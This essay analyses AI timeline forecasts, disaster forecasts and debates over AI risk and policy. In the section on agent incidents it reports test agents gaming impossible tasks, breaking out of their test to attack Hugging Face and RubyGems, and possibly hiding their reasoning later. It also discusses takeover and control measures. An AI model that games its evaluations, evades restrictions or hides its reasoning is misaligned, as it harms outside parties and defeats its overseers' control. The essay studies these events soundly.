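Counting from May 2026, the dates run from July 2027 to September 2029. All four calculations use the same model's results, so the spread of more than two years comes only from the choice of success rate and trend. The earliest date could be even earlier, because 16 hours is a minimum and METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. How METR counts cheating matters almost as much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two most extreme ways of counting it gave results at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months at the faster pace.

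### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The most striking objection concerns the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still pass every threshold by the end of 2028. Such a curve might be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but titotal found little argument for choosing it and no allowance for uncertainty about the 10%.

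The critique also showed that the simulation didn't directly use the S-shaped curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic had entered their own date ranges for saturation, which differed from the curve and from each other. Lifland said the curve had informed their judgement, but the curve itself depended on their assumption of a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted a curve without that assumption, it levelled off near the scores AI had already reached, which titotal didn't believe either.

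titotal drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible rationale. METR's steady trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A curve that levelled off at 10 hours never reached either. The two fastest curves, one of which used Jurkovic's median assumptions, reached his threshold in mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts that the speed-up bug was real and says fixing it delayed the median date by about nine months. After the group made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of its own, Lifland's horizon-method median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

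The group still defends the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given that curve more weight than 45%. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. It also argues that very long tasks all depend on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year task needs to learn little more to do a two-year task. These are reasons to expect growth to accelerate eventually, but not necessarily between horizons of a few hours and a few months, the range that decides whether the date is 2027 or 2031. The first argument also depends on how one defines success. METR measures how often a model completes a task, and people also complete long tasks less often than short ones.

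Lifland defends publishing such a model by arguing that people can't avoid assuming something about dates. Someone who decides to spend years at law school assumes that lawyers will still be in demand afterwards, even if they never put a number on it. This is a good argument for making a forecast, but a weaker one for presenting it with simulations that look more precise than the guesses behind them.

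The Mythos reading came about 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allows a rough check of the forecasts. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a seven-month doubling would have given one hour, a steady 4.5-month doubling about 2.2 hours, and the accelerating curve about 2.9 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos was 3.1 hours. That counts against the seven-month doubling and effectively rules out titotal's two fastest curves, which predicted about 250 hours by the middle of the year. But METR has changed its tasks since 2025 and its estimates have wide margins of error, so one reading isn't enough to choose between the steady 4.5-month doubling and the accelerating curve, which give almost the same horizon in 2026 but very different ones in 2029.

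### Speed-ups and revenue as alternatives

The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025 and revised the new one in August 2026. The group now forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group therefore added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

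A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that the current speed-up was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

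The answer depends heavily on the present speed-up, which researchers have struggled to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from there would take 44 months, while starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would take 13. The survey deserves little weight because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Kokotajlo replies that even if staff exaggerate, the growth in their answers is informative unless they are exaggerating more and more. That argument supports his estimate of the doubling time but not his estimate of the present speed-up.

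Revenue is easier to measure, and it comes from customers who presumably find the product useful. According to the update, the leading company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells rather than uses for research. The forecasters still have to guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

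Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, speed-ups and revenue gave him basically the same date, and this made him slightly more confident in it. But he chose the assumptions for all three himself. He and his co-authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought his version of the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

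The group also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a late arrival won't mean the forecast was wrong.

### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each measured change with the change in the story and finds that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. Because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, the group averaged within categories first. Weighting all 15 equally would have given 75%.

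Some individual results were further off. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was on schedule compared with the group's simulation (1.04 times the predicted pace), but well behind compared with the graph the group had published (0.66 times). titotal had already pointed out that the graph didn't come from the model.

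By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, it would arrive in early 2028. This method assumes that events are following the same path as the story at a different speed. The forecasters are also judging their own predictions, though they did record clear misses, including the prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

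Other forecasters have erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, participants expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the result was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters of biological risk underestimated how well models would do on a virology test and overestimated how well novices would do with them. Correcting only the first error would probably have made the second one worse.

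Even perfect forecasts of test scores wouldn't settle when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect it before 2030 tend to predict faster progress on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But some people expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, not because they expect lower scores. A record score wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

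Published median forecasts for general AI are far apart. In late July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, gives 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the institute requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's dates are also conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median participant gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the dates would be later.

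### Forecasts of harm

None of these dates predicts when AI will injure people. Building an automated coder would not in itself injure anyone, and a much weaker system could cause a disaster if somebody connected it to the wrong equipment. A few other forecasts are about harm itself.

Metaculus' question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in economic damage (in 2021 dollars). The median forecast was 75% on an early version of the page. By October 2025, Metaculus' list of questions showed a median of 80% from 141 forecasters. On the same list, the forecast for a larger event, with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, was 40%, up from 25% earlier, though only 41 people had answered.

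The 80% chance of a disaster depends on an unusual definition of disaster. Financial losses alone can qualify, so an error in trading software could settle the question without injuring anyone. In other ways the definition is narrow. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the AI system has to behave unexpectedly, and that events don't count if a person told it to do harm or if the cause was human negligence, such as a failure to monitor it. The fires in French shops would not qualify even if investigators proved that the attackers had used AI, and neither would an epidemic that somebody started deliberately with a chatbot's help. After most serious accidents, somebody claims that a company was careless, so people might dispute whether even a crash with 100 deaths counted.

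Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a clearer rule for cause, a version of the but-for test. The site's users bet play money on whether AI's decisions, actions or output will directly cause an incident that would not have happened without AI. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths alone would meet the $1 billion threshold. In October 2025, the odds of such an incident by the end of each year were 8% for 2025, 25% for 2026, 45% for 2027, 54% for 2028, 62% for 2029 and 71% for 2030.

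These cumulative odds give a chance for each year, assuming nothing has happened before then. For 2026 it is (25 − 8) / (100 − 8), or about 18%. It rises to 27% for 2027 and is between 16% and 24% for each of the next three years. The market is small, so the exact numbers mean little, but its users evidently didn't expect the yearly danger to keep doubling along with the time horizon.

In May 2026, a smaller Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, put the chance of an incident causing more than $100 million in damage that year at 25%. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Many people would call that a loss of control, but the public accounts describe no damage on that scale.

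Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports an MIT study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. If companies stay on their current course, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, at 21.5%.

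The 18 figures are hard to combine. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, that probability could be much closer to 21.5%.

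## What the gap is taken to show about risk

Forecasters treat the gap between test scores and real-world results as a delay and argue about its length. Other writers use the gap to argue about the danger of AI. Some say that slow adoption gives society decades to prepare. Others say that the danger is speculative, that current methods of building AI are near their limits, or that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. Each argument starts from something true about AI today but also depends on a premise that is harder to establish.

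### Does slow adoption leave decades to prepare?

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took a long time to transform society. They argue that a better model has little effect until somebody builds products with it, people adopt them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the layout around production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because it is hard to test a complex system for every situation that will arise. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the largest economic and social effects will take decades, which leaves time to adapt.

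"AI as Normal Technology" gives good evidence that adoption can be slow. It cites a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic's sepsis alarm also shows why caution makes sense. The alarm checked, among other clues, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That clue improved its score on old records but couldn't help a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the illness.

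In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the last stage, in which organisations adapt, had not really started even in software engineering. He made an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

AI could become dangerous soon even if it changes the economy slowly. AI companies use their own models almost immediately, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Attackers don't need to reorganise a workforce to use them either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), explaining that their argument about jobs depends on the speed of adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. On their account, slow adoption is therefore not a reason to worry less about cyberattacks.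 They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Agents that act without permission are a bigger problem for the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that risks come mainly from deployment and that a system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with access to the company.

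The evidence on dangerous uses is also mixed. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, yet Waymo drove over a third of its 271 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. The SANS survey found industrial organisations already using or piloting AI in their plants. Adoption can be slow for years and then speed up once a product works, so slow average adoption across the economy gives a particular industry little protection.

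*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That might explain why people read the essay, but it isn't evidence against it.

### What the absence of a catastrophe can prove

Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI system does enormous damage by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements later resolved the question. A risk that is speculative in this sense can still be worth investigating urgently.

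People often argue more simply that if serious danger were near, AI would have caused a catastrophe by now, and since it hasn't, the danger must be far off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much weight this argument deserves. The revised odds of a view equal its original odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that view is right, divided by the probability of the evidence if the rival view is right.

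Suppose a catastrophe by now had a 10% chance if danger is near and a 1% chance if it is far. The chance of seeing no catastrophe was then 90% on the first view and 99% on the second, so

new odds that danger is near = old odds × 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ old odds × 0.91.

Someone who thought the two views equally likely should lower their estimate that danger is near from 50% to about 48%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the inputs, because they think nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI catastrophe. But the 1% hardly matters, since the multiplier would only fall to 0.90 even if a catastrophe were impossible on the view that danger is far. The 10% matters much more. If someone had given a catastrophe by now a 90% chance, its absence would cut the odds of their view roughly tenfold. Its absence counts much less against the view of someone who expected one in the 2030s.

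The record is also short. AI caused no catastrophe in the four years after ChatGPT's release, but if the risk were the same every year, that would rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%, with 95% confidence. Waymo's mileage is useful because it includes hundreds of millions of chances for something to go wrong, whereas this record has only four yearly observations.

The absence of accidents would be stronger evidence against a view that predicted frequent smaller disasters first. Suppose we should expect an average of five serious but limited accidents by now if danger is near, and half an accident if it is far. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, if danger is near and e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, if it is far. Having no accidents would therefore divide the odds that danger is near by about 90. Two accidents would leave the odds almost unchanged, and three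 would multiply them by 11.

The result then depends on what counts as an accident. The record supports the view if it predicted events like the agent break-ins of 2026, but counts against it if it predicted that such agents would already be injuring people, since no such injury is publicly known. Most of the break-ins came from a few companies with similar faults in their tests, so they weren't independent, and multiplying the odds by ten for each one would exaggerate their weight as evidence.

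### Limits that might belong to the method

Other critics attribute AI's weak real-world results to how it is built. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks recognise patterns but become unreliable when a case differs from their training data, and that more data and computing power won't fix this. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't plan properly and that text alone can't give them an understanding of the physical world. Both conclude that human-level AI will require a different design.

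LeCun and Marcus disagree about what the gap means for risk. LeCun has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and told a US Senate committee that AI needed safety reviews like those for medicines. He worries about powerful companies releasing systems that don't work reliably. So even if the critics are right about the technical limits, that doesn't show that AI is safe.

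Some of the predicted limits didn't last. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions like that. Marcus can reply that developers have since added tools such as calculators and programs that run code, which is close to the mix of neural networks and explicit rules he recommended. That may vindicate his view of neural networks, but it doesn't make the resulting systems less dangerous, because a data theft does a company the same harm whether the neural network or a conventional program found the security flaw.

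LeCun has also given a mathematical argument, which treats each word of an answer like a step in a long task. If a model has a chance *e* of making a fatal error with each word, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Like the calculation for a ten-step task without checks, this leaves out corrections, and even then it sets no fixed ceiling. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of success falls to half after 69 words. With an error rate of 0.1%, it takes 693. An improvement in accuracy that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

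Other failures have been harder to fix. Narayanan described tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. To assess reliability, his team measured whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways people can repair.

Two agents with the same accuracy score can differ in reliability. Suppose both score 70%. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would get the same job right ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between such agents.

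Poor reliability makes some dangers less likely. An agent that often fails would have trouble carrying out a long plan that depended on every step, and a careful plant operator won't let it control a boiler. But if a less careful operator does, poor reliability makes an accident more likely. It also does little to stop an attacker who can try many targets.

Narayanan adds that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at tasks requiring creativity. This may explain much of the gap between test scores and performance in ordinary work, but it is little reassurance about hacking, because an attacker or a developer training a model can easily check whether a password works or a server has crashed.

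### The distraction argument

According to an opinion essay in the science magazine Undark, one reason the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to focus on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm AI does now. The broader distraction argument is that the public and politicians have limited attention, so the more they give to extinction, the less they will have for discrimination, misinformation and unsafe products.

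Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test the part of this argument that concerns the public. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about immediate harms or possible benefits. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than catastrophe to begin with, and the catastrophe headlines increased their worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms.

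*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as a refutation of the distraction argument. The result is good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, when they could worry about one more problem without giving anything up. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has fewer left for bias if it uses some on extinction, and a newspaper's front page has limited space. The experiments also couldn't show what years of such headlines would do, or why companies choose the risks they talk about. Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

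A better test of the political version would be to track how legislators, journalists and funders divided their time and money before and after a surge of interest in existential risk. In the autumn of 2026, the eight state lawsuits against OpenAI came only weeks after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development, which fits the idea that both kinds of concern can grow together. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many suits there would have been otherwise. Some measures would also help with both problems. For example, an independent auditor with access to a company's records could look for both dangerous abilities and harm to teenagers.

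### Why both sides claim the agent incidents

The break-ins of 2026 provided new evidence but changed fewer minds than one might expect. AI safety researchers had long warned that agents pursuing a goal would find ways around their restrictions. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of the tasks in OpenAI's test were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Many safety researchers concluded that developers can't yet make agents pursue goals as intended, and that the problem will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

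Security specialists mostly saw a company that had failed to isolate dangerous software. Other critics objected to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. A law scholar argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) that it makes the companies seem helpless. Computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will try every available option, so the companies should have expected this behavior.

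That objection is to the safety researchers' language, but it supports their prediction. If the behaviour was foreseeable, the people who foresaw it were right. The safety researchers disagree with the security specialists mainly about the remedy. They emphasise *alignment*, making an agent's goals match what people want, while the security specialists emphasise *control*, limiting what an agent can do whatever its goals are. A break-in requires both to fail, so each group can cite the failure it had warned about.

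In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they had underestimated how uneven AI's progress would be, and therefore how quickly it could improve at hacking. These concessions are substantial because the 2025 essay had relied on careful organisations and gradual deployment to keep dangerous systems away from important jobs.

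They still think the incidents support their belief that problems will appear gradually. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and people noticed them while they were still far from causing serious harm. They say known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that more capable agents will need better ones.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, drew a much darker conclusion. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that later groups of agents will hide better, so there may not be another warning this clear. Her 50% is a judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. Hacking a website may also be easier than taking over anything larger, which would require agents to keep running after their developer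 tried to stop them and then obtain resources that people were trying to deny them.

The incidents didn't settle the dispute because both sides could have expected clumsy agents to break out of a badly secured test and get caught, which makes them weak evidence for either side. The timing of discovery is a better test. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, before they attacked Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in September, after outside researchers had uncovered it. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the attack came to light before it caused serious harm, but a delay of two months or more is a reason to doubt that people will always notice in time. Cotra's view will gain support if later incidents take longer to find, and Kapoor and Narayanan's will if companies install strong controls and the break-ins stop, provided that outsiders can check that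 they have.

### Acting on test results or waiting for recorded harm

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may impose measures that are useless or harmful, but if they wait, they may run out of time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that early measures are more likely to be counterproductive but argues that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't acceptable when the possible harm is severe.

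A simple calculation shows why they can't just compare the costs. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of disaster is above

1 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.2%.

Forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak fall on both sides of that threshold. The safeguard is well worth its cost if the risk is 1% a year, but not if it is 0.005%. This range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such probabilities are too uncertain to guide policy. It doesn't support waiting, however, because a government that waits is also relying on an uncertain judgment that the risk is low.

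Acting too early has drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that restrictions on AI models fall on companies and users who have done nothing wrong, and can keep useful tools from the people defending hospitals and power grids. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also argue that freely available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions would gain little time. A few months can still help if defenders use them to repair their systems, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan are less opposed to testing models before release.

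Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Stronger passwords and manual controls at a water utility would help against any attacker, with or without AI. But they acknowledge that governments have been slow to pay for such protections, so these may not be in place when they are needed.

Waiting too long can also do harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for better evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. The tobacco case doesn't fully match AI, because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking was killing people. Governments were slow to act on recorded harm rather than on laboratory predictions. The case is more useful as a warning about who controls the evidence. *The California Report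 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how the suppression of independent research on tobacco limited consumers' choices and led to expensive lawsuits. AI companies likewise hold most of the chat logs, test results and usage figures that outsiders would need to measure harm.

Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor support similar measures, including mandatory reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are much less burdensome than banning a model, and would be useful whichever side is right about the larger risk. But a government would still have to decide what to do about a model that has alarming test results but no record of harming anyone.

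How long a company can safely wait for evidence of harm before adding safeguards depends on the kind of harm. Driverless cars crash often enough for regulators to learn from accidents, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco. The suspension came too late for that pedestrian, but before the cars could injure many more people in the same way. With an engineered epidemic, the first recorded harm could be thousands of deaths, and safeguards that take months to develop would come too late. If a company adds those safeguards early and they prove unnecessary, some scientists will have gone without useful answers, but the company can then remove the safeguards.
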